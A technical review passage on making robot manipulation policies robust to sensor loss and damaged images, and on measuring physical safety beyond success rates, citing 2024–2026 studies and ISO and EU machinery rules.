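The final m in the formula indicates to the policy which inputs are present, and a toy example shows why this matters. Suppose a policy adds a contribution x from the camera to a contribution y from touch, and the correct movement is always 1. With both inputs present, x + y should be 1, but with only one, its contribution alone should be 1. If training covers the three cases equally often and the policy can't distinguish them, the squared error is smallest at x = y = 2/3. The robot then moves a third too far when both sensors work and a third too little when one is missing. Real networks are more flexible and may recognise a blank image, but a dead touch pad can give the same readings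 as one that is touching nothing.

Masking is an old idea in robotics. *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation* (2017) used it for driving and found that it slightly lowered final performance when all sensors worked. *Simple Masked Training Strategies Yield Control Policies That Are Robust* (Peri, Pandit and colleagues, 2024) applied it to policies that learn by trial and error. On simulated manipulation tasks, these policies kept about 70% to 80% of their performance with only one of several colour and depth views left. On Cassie, a real two-legged robot, the ordinary policy fell over when a shin sensor failed, while the policy trained with masking kept walking even without any of the four sensors tested. In simulation, using a separate network to predict the missing readings worked less well than masking.

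Those results are limited because the software did not have to identify which sensor had failed, and the researchers never removed a sensor that the robot's low-level controller needed.

The evidence on random masking in imitation learning is mixed. *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* tested three policies on six tasks with a two-armed robot, with five trials per task. In the vision-loss test, each time the policy planned an action chunk, the software had a 10% chance of hiding all three cameras.

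| Training | All inputs present | Brief vision loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Random masking | 4 of 30 | Not tested |
| Targeted masking | 15 of 30 | 15 of 30 |

The targeted method hides whichever modality currently receives the most attention. It also rewards an even spread of attention by subtracting a multiple of the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

from the training error, where pᵢ is the share of attention that modality i receives. H is largest when all the shares are equal. Random masking lacked this term, and 95% of attention was on vision at the end of its training. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the choice of what to hide or the entropy term made the difference.

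### How masking can waste a good sensor

A policy can become robust to a sensor's failure by learning to ignore that sensor. *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (2023) reports a simulated walking policy that did this after training with noise on one sensor. That sensor carried little useful information, so ignoring it was sensible. Ignoring a valuable sensor would worsen performance on every normal run and improve it only on the few runs with a fault.

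The targeted method may have had this problem on one task. The policy trained the ordinary way closed a zipper in three of five attempts, while the policy trained with the targeted method failed to grasp the tab in all five. The researchers suggest that weaker reliance on vision may make precise grasping harder. With so few attempts, though, the difference could be chance.

Training only on perfect data has the opposite risk. *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?* (2026) trained policies on complete depth images, then gave them images with holes, where a real depth camera returns no distance. At the real camera's rate of holes, two of the three policies did 14 and 27 points worse than policies that had never used depth. Policies trained on images with holes did no better when the holes were removed. Both results suggest that training largely fixes how much a policy relies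 on a sensor, so engineers should mask inputs during training about as often, and in the same ways, as they expect those inputs to fail.

The loss of a sensor is easier to prepare for when it is planned. *Multi-Resolution Tactile Imitation Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Manipulation* (2026) leaves one fast touch sensor out of half of the training sequences because the finished robot won't have it.

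### Losing a camera partway through a task

In *Learning to Act Under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied cameras that stop during a task and stay off. They used 900 simulated kitchen scenes. When a policy solved a scene with every camera working, they reran it and cut the wrist camera, the outside cameras or all of them at 30%, 45% or 60% of the policy's normal completion time.

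The MINT method combines masked training with predicted images. If the wrist camera fails, the software shifts that camera's last image to continue the recent motion. If the outside cameras fail, a video model uses the robot's actions to predict what they would show. The table gives results for GR00T N1.5. Each camera-loss figure is the success rate on scenes that the same version had already solved, averaged over tasks and the three moments at which the cameras failed.

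| Version | All cameras working | Wrist camera lost | Outside cameras lost | All cameras lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.0% | 27.0% | 31.3% | 8.7% |
| More training without masking, plus predicted images | 53.2% | 41.4% | 39.7% | 18.3% |
| Masked training only | 54.0% | 53.2% | 50.2% | 24.6% |
| Masked training and predicted images (MINT) | 54.4% | 54.6% | 56.0% | 25.3% |

Masking did not visibly reduce performance when all cameras were working. Jiang and colleagues suggest that it may have improved normal performance, but the version with the same amount of extra training and no masking improved almost as much. Random masking did poorly on the two-armed robot. One possible reason for the difference is that MINT started from a policy that could already do the tasks and kept every camera on in 60% of its training examples.

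Masked training provided most of the protection. Predicted images helped mainly when the outside cameras failed early, raising success from 40.5% to 50.4%. They made almost no difference when all the cameras failed.

The benefit also varied between models. When the wrist camera failed early, MINT raised GR00T N1.5's success rate from 16.5% to 45.7% but left π0.5's at about 16%. The outside cameras probably showed enough to finish many of these tasks, but π0.5 didn't learn to use them as well. On a real robot, with ten trials per task and condition, GR00T N1.5 with MINT outperformed the original model in every test with a missing camera.

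MINT adds no delay while the cameras work. After an outside camera fails, the video model needs 9.2 GiB of graphics memory, and each prediction takes about 100 trillion calculations, compared with 2.5 trillion for one query to GR00T N1.5.

A predicted image can look convincing and be wrong, so the software keeps checking it. The video model also predicts the wrist view, which the robot can still see. If the predicted and real wrist images differ too much, the software stops using predictions for the rest of the rollout. It also stops after 64 control steps, or 3.2 seconds. These checks can miss changes outside the wrist camera's view. If somebody moves a bowl there, the wrist prediction may stay accurate while the predicted outside view still shows the bowl in its old place.

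### Repairing a damaged image

When a camera still works but its picture is damaged, software can try to repair the picture before the policy receives it. Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs*, trained a network on pairs of clean and damaged images from simulated tasks. They left the policy itself unchanged. These are the results for π0.5 on ten long LIBERO tasks:

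| Damage to the image | Without repair | With repair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 89% |
| Black lines over half of the image | 2% | 87% |
| Black lines over a fifth of the image | 62% | 89% |
| Black square in the centre | 65% | 89% |
| Water drops | 68% | 87% |
| Random noise | 87% | 79% |

The repair worked very well against black lines but reduced performance against noise, which π0.5 already tolerated. It also lowered the success rate of a smaller model, SmolVLA, on undamaged images, from 58% to 47% on one benchmark and from 43% to 33% on another. The paper suggests switching the repair on only when the software detects damage, but the result would then depend on how well the software does so.

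Repair takes 10 to 50 milliseconds per image, during which a hand moving at 0.2 metres per second travels up to a centimetre.

A repaired image contains no new information about the scene. If S is the scene, x′ the damaged image and x̂ the repaired one, then

I(S; x̂) ≤ I(S; x′),

where I measures how much the image reveals about the scene. Repair can still help, because the policy learned from clean images and may be unable to use the information left in a damaged one. Black lines leave strips of every object visible, so the network has a good basis for filling the gaps.

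A black square is different because it can hide a whole object. The network learned from one successful rollout of each task in the same benchmark, so it may be filling in what is usually there. If a cup had moved behind the square, the network could draw it in its usual place, and the policy would reach there with no sign of a fault. Training makes such errors harder to spot because it partly rewards the network for producing images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones.

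### When stopping is better

A policy that can continue after losing a sensor won't always finish the task. If q is the chance that continuing ends in failure, F the cost of a failure and C the cost of stopping for help, continuing is worthwhile only when

q × F < C

Suppose stopping takes two minutes of a technician's time and a failed attempt takes ten minutes to clean up. The robot should then continue only if q is below 20%. In the kitchen tests, GR00T N1.5 with MINT failed in 44% of the scenes after losing the outside cameras and in 75% after losing all its cameras. With those times, it should stop in both cases, even though MINT greatly improved its success rate. If a failed attempt takes no more time than stopping, the robot may as well try.

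Stopping also has risks. When Peri and colleagues cut the power to Cassie's motors while it was squatting, the robot fell over. A robot arm fixed to a table can usually hold still, but if it is pressing a jammed plug against a socket, holding its position maintains the force. Backing away would be safer, but the robot needs at least one working sensor to know which way to go.

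## What must be measured before such a robot works around people?

A robot can complete its task and still be unsafe. It might crack the casing while inserting a plug, or swing its elbow past somebody's face on the way to the socket. Both attempts would count as successes, so a success rate can't show whether the robot is fit to work near people.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *Tabero*. They replayed recorded demonstrations on a simulated robot with touch-sensitive fingers. On one task, 45 of 50 replays succeeded, but the peak force on the object averaged 490 newtons, about the weight of a 50 kg person. The 90% success rate alone would not have revealed this force. The replays used a stiff controller that pushes hard against anything in its way, so a learned policy might press much less.

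A policy that fails more often doesn't always collide more often. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) tested three policies that flipped and served a pancake with two real robot arms. The best succeeded in 15 of 18 attempts without hitting anything. The next succeeded in 11 of 17 and had collisions in two. The worst succeeded in 4 of 23 but had no collisions.

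### Measures beyond success

| Measure | What to record | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Peak force | Highest force during the attempt | A moderate squeeze that lasts too long |
| Average force | Mean force while in contact | A short, hard blow |
| Contact duration | Time with the force above a set threshold | How hard the contact was |
| Closest approach | Smallest distance between a person and any part of the robot | How fast the robot was moving |
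| Damage | Share of attempts that damage something, including successful ones | Hidden cracks and gradual wear |
| Recovery | Share of errors the robot corrects without help | Excessive force during the correction |
| Time to stop | Time from the start of the danger until the robot is still | How far it travelled |
| Human interventions | Number per hour, with the reason for each | Dangers that nobody noticed |

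Peak force can be much higher than average force. If a robot presses on a person's arm with 5 newtons for ten seconds, except for a 0.05-second blow of 150 newtons, the average is only 5.7 newtons. The area of contact matters too, because the same force hurts more through a screwdriver tip than through a padded palm.

Testers should start the clock for stopping time when the danger begins, not when the software notices it. If a hand moves at speed v, the system takes time t to react and the brakes slow the hand at a rate a, the hand travels

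d = vt + v²/(2a)

before it stops. At 0.5 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 5 metres per second squared, that is 12.5 cm. A camera delay of another 0.2 seconds would add 10 cm.

Near misses call for a margin as well as a yes-or-no count. Kress-Gazit and colleagues propose scoring how close each attempt came to breaking a rule. For a rule that the robot must stay at least d_safe from people, the score would be

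margin = smallest value over time of (distance to the nearest person − d_safe)

If the limit is 30 cm and the arm passes at 32 cm, the robot has obeyed the rule with 2 cm to spare. Counting violations would not distinguish this from passing at two metres.

Testers also have to decide in advance how to score an attempt that a person rescued. When three members of the Kress-Gazit team watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate and then tip the cup over on the table, two called it a failure and one a success. If a technician pushes the arm away from a colleague's hand and the robot then finishes the job, recording only "success" would omit the most important event.

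### How Tabero measures gentleness

Tabero is a simulated benchmark in which instructions specify how firmly to hold an object, such as "gently pick up the milk and place it in the basket". Wu and colleagues rebuilt tasks from LIBERO in another simulator and added touch sensors to the robot's two fingers. From the force vectors on the left and right fingers, they calculate

grip force = 2 × min(|F_left,z|, |F_right,z|)
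applied force = −(F_left + F_right)

where z is the direction in which the fingers squeeze. Grip force is the squeeze itself. Applied force is what remains when the two squeezes cancel, such as when the hand pushes an object against a table. Tabero's four gentleness measures are the average and peak of each.

The main tests used nine tasks in which the robot puts groceries in a basket. The researchers trained policies on data with firm and gentle grasps, setting the gentle ones to 25% or 10% of full force.

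| Policy and gentle setting | Instruction | Success | Average grip | Peak grip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With touch, 25% | Firm | 87% | 31.3 N | 61.3 N |
| With touch, 25% | Gentle | 79% | 8.5 N | 19.9 N |
| With touch, 10% | Firm | 86% | 32.4 N | 62.7 N |
| With touch, 10% | Gentle | 52% | 3.7 N | 11.4 N |
| Without touch, 10% | Firm | 86% | 35.8 N | 65.7 N |
| Without touch, 10% | Gentle | 87% | 34.6 N | 65.0 N |

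On success rate alone, the policy without touch looks best at gentle tasks. It simply gripped as hard as before.

Wu and colleagues attribute this to the missing touch feedback, but that policy had also learned from data with only open and close commands for the gripper. In another of their tests, which better separates these two possible causes, a policy with no touch input was trained to output a target force. It averaged 3.1 newtons under gentle instructions and succeeded 45% of the time, though its grip controller still used the finger sensors to adjust the squeeze. Giving the policy touch input raised success to 52%, so most of the gentleness came from choosing a target force and having a controller follow it.

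Gentle gripping made failure more likely, especially at the 10% setting, where objects tend to slip. A dropped knife or glass of hot water can also hurt someone, so testers should report force and success together.

The policy also handled unfamiliar adverbs poorly. When told to pick something up "lightly", it gripped with 14.5 newtons on average, about four times the force it used for "gently" and "softly", which it had learned. "Forcefully" produced 18.1 newtons, well below the 32.4 for "firmly" and "tightly". Wu and colleagues see these intermediate forces as a sign that the policy partly understands the words. Partial understanding may be useful for ordinary handling, but a force limit that protects people shouldn't depend on which adverb someone chooses.

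Tabero's measures also have gaps. "Peak" is the mean of the highest 5% of readings in an attempt. At 20 readings a second, a ten-second attempt has 200 readings, so its peak is the mean of the highest ten. If one of those is 100 newtons and the other nine are 10 newtons, the reported peak is 19 newtons. The measures also cover only the fingers, so the robot's elbow could hit somebody without changing the results. Gentle instructions cut peak grip force from 62.7 to 11.4 newtons at the 10% setting, but cut peak applied force only from 6.9 to 5.1 newtons, so a robot that holds a cup softly may still bump it into things.

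### What simulation can establish

Simulation is good for comparing policies. Testers can repeat the same scene, record the force at every contact and try faults that would be dangerous on a real robot. The absolute forces are less trustworthy, because they depend on how the simulator models contact. In Tabero, the steady grip force is roughly

F ≈ Kδ

where K is the stiffness setting of the gripper and δ is how far the software commands the fingers to close beyond the object's surface. With δ at 10 mm, a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre gives 20 newtons, and a stiffness of 200 gives 2. A real finger pad also wears, warms up and slides. Wu and colleagues tested only in simulation, so their results can show that one policy grips more softly than another, but not that a real hand would stay below a given limit.

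*OpenViTac* tested seven policies on eight tasks, both in simulation and on a real robot, and averaged each policy's success over the tasks. The correlation between the simulated and real averages was 0.967, where 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line. The same two policies came first and second in both settings. With only seven points, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.79 to 0.995, but the result supports using the simulator to rank policies.

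A high correlation doesn't mean the success rates match. If the simulator overstated every policy's success by 30 points, the correlation could still be perfect. The next table averages the seven policies' results on three of the tasks and on all eight.

| Task | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Assemble gears | 77% | 34% |
| Open a drawer | 93% | 56% |
| Move a potato chip | 48% | 81% |
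| All eight tasks | 45% | 41% |

The simulator was far too optimistic about gears and drawers and far too pessimistic about chips. These errors largely cancel in the overall average.

Agreement on averages is even weaker evidence about rare failures. Each policy made 170 real attempts. If a policy did something dangerous once in 1,000 attempts, there would be an 84% chance of not seeing it in that test. Ruling out such a rate would take about 3,000 attempts. More simulated attempts help only if the simulator includes the cause of the failure, such as a loose cable or a drifting force sensor.

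The correlation also can't distinguish a policy that stops when a part jams from one that pushes harder, because both attempts count as failures. Only one of *OpenViTac*'s 11 simulated tasks, moving the chip, explicitly counts damage as a failure. GPT-6 Astra's high scores on this benchmark therefore can't show that it is safe around people, and Astra wasn't among the seven policies in the comparison.

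Touch may also transfer less well than vision from simulation to real robots. When *OpenViTac* added 500 simulated demonstrations to 100 real ones, average success on two real tasks rose by 20 percentage points for the camera-only π0.5 and 15 points for the paper's touch policy. The paper suggests that unrealistic touch signals may explain part of this five-point gap, though the gap amounts to only two attempts in 40.

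Real-world tests can become outdated too. One shirt-folding policy tested by Kress-Gazit and colleagues succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts, but in none of eight after somebody reorganised the lab. Teams should repeat safety tests after the robot, its software or its surroundings change.

### Keeping safety functions independent of the policy

Because no practical number of tests can cover everything a learned policy might do, engineers limit its actions. The policy outputs a movement, and separate software or hardware checks it. A speed limit slows the movement, a force limit stops or reverses the arm when it presses too hard, and an emergency stop lets a person halt the robot. These functions should work whatever the policy outputs. The guard program in *ForceHarness*, for example, enforces its force limits regardless of the general model's commands.

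A separate safety program isn't enough if it uses the same faulty sensor data as the controller. Suppose the controller tightens the grip until the force sensor reads 10 newtons, and the safety program stops the robot if the reading reaches 15. If the sensor registers only half the true force, the robot grips with 20 newtons while the sensor reads 10. The safety program never stops the robot, and the grasp looks normal in the log. In Tabero, the policy and the grip controller use the same finger sensors, so a sensor fault could cause errors in both.

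| Shared part and fault | Effect on the policy | Effect on the safety function |
|---|---|---|
| Force sensor reads too low | Presses too hard | Force limit acts too late |
| Joint sensor freezes | Misjudges where the arm is | Speed limit may treat a moving joint as still |
| Camera is blocked | Doesn't register a person | Camera-based person detector doesn't either |
| Computer stalls | Sends no new commands | May not send a stop command |

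Missing data is the easiest case, because the safety function can stop the robot whenever readings fail to arrive. A frozen or drifting sensor is harder to detect, but a second sensor can reveal the fault if their readings disagree. The robot can then stop without identifying which sensor is right. This check fails if both sensors drift together, as two force sensors beside the same hot motor might.

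A sensor can also work correctly but measure in the wrong place. A wrist sensor barely registers a squeeze, so a wrist force limit may not trigger when a gripper closes on somebody's finger. The gripper therefore needs its own limit. The learned failure detectors in earlier sections can give an extra warning, but they make errors on new tasks, so they are a poor substitute for a fixed limit.

Stopping can also be dangerous, since an arm that freezes while pressing someone against a table keeps them trapped. Testers should measure what happens after the stop, including the remaining force and whether the robot drops anything.

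### What standards and law require

ISO 10218, revised in 2025, is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Its first part covers the robot, and its second covers the robot's integration into a workplace. According to Humanoid Liability, an unofficial website about humanoid safety rules, the second part now includes the force and pressure limits for human contact that used to be in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066. A robot that passes a force test with a working sensor may still exceed those limits after the sensor drifts, so testers should repeat the test with sensor faults.

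The British standards body BSI notes that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot moving around. A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to cover legged and other self-balancing industrial robots, including humanoids. In mid-2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation, so it was still several steps from publication. It applies only to workplaces closed to the public, and a planned second part will cover integrating the robots into particular applications. The published scope mentions possible instability without power, but not sensor faults or learned behaviour.

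Robots in shops and homes come under a different standard, ISO 13482 for service robots, and a revised edition is in ISO's approval phase. Xinhua reported on 2 December 2026 that China is also planning mandatory standards for humanoids, including standards for mechanical and electrical safety.

In the European Union, a new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive, as a Northern Ireland Assembly document confirms. Several of the European Union's requirements bear directly on sensor faults:

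- If a component of a protective device is missing or fails, the moving parts must stop or be unable to start.
- Losing power or a network connection must not create a hazard, and the machine must not drop what it is holding. This matters for robots that query a large model over a network.
- Where a wrong connection could create a risk, the design must make it impossible or, failing that, the manufacturer must provide information to prevent it. Swapped fingertip cables could be such a case.
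- Emergency stops must back up other safeguards, not replace them.

If a force limit relies on the same touch pad as the policy, that pad becomes part of a protective device. The clause on protective devices doesn't specify whether a sensor that drifts but keeps sending readings has "failed", or how many faults or rollouts to test.

The regulation addresses learned behaviour most clearly when machine learning performs a safety function. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and machinery with such systems built in, among the products that an outside body must assess. On that wording, a robot with a learned policy and a conventional force limiter might not need this assessment. Cristal Standards (2025), a website about technical standards, notes that the regulation has no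 explicit technical definition of "self-evolving", which leaves room for argument about whether the term covers policies that stop learning before sale.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires the European Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI in machinery. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's rules, which address risks such as unpredictable behaviour and poor robustness.

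Whether a robot's policy falls under those requirements may depend on the definition of a "safety component". Under the 2026 law, an AI system doesn't perform a safety function merely because it is part of a machine or automates its work. But the definition also includes any component whose failure endangers people. A policy that only moves boxes has no safety function, but it may still meet the definition because it could injure someone if it mistakes an arm for a box.
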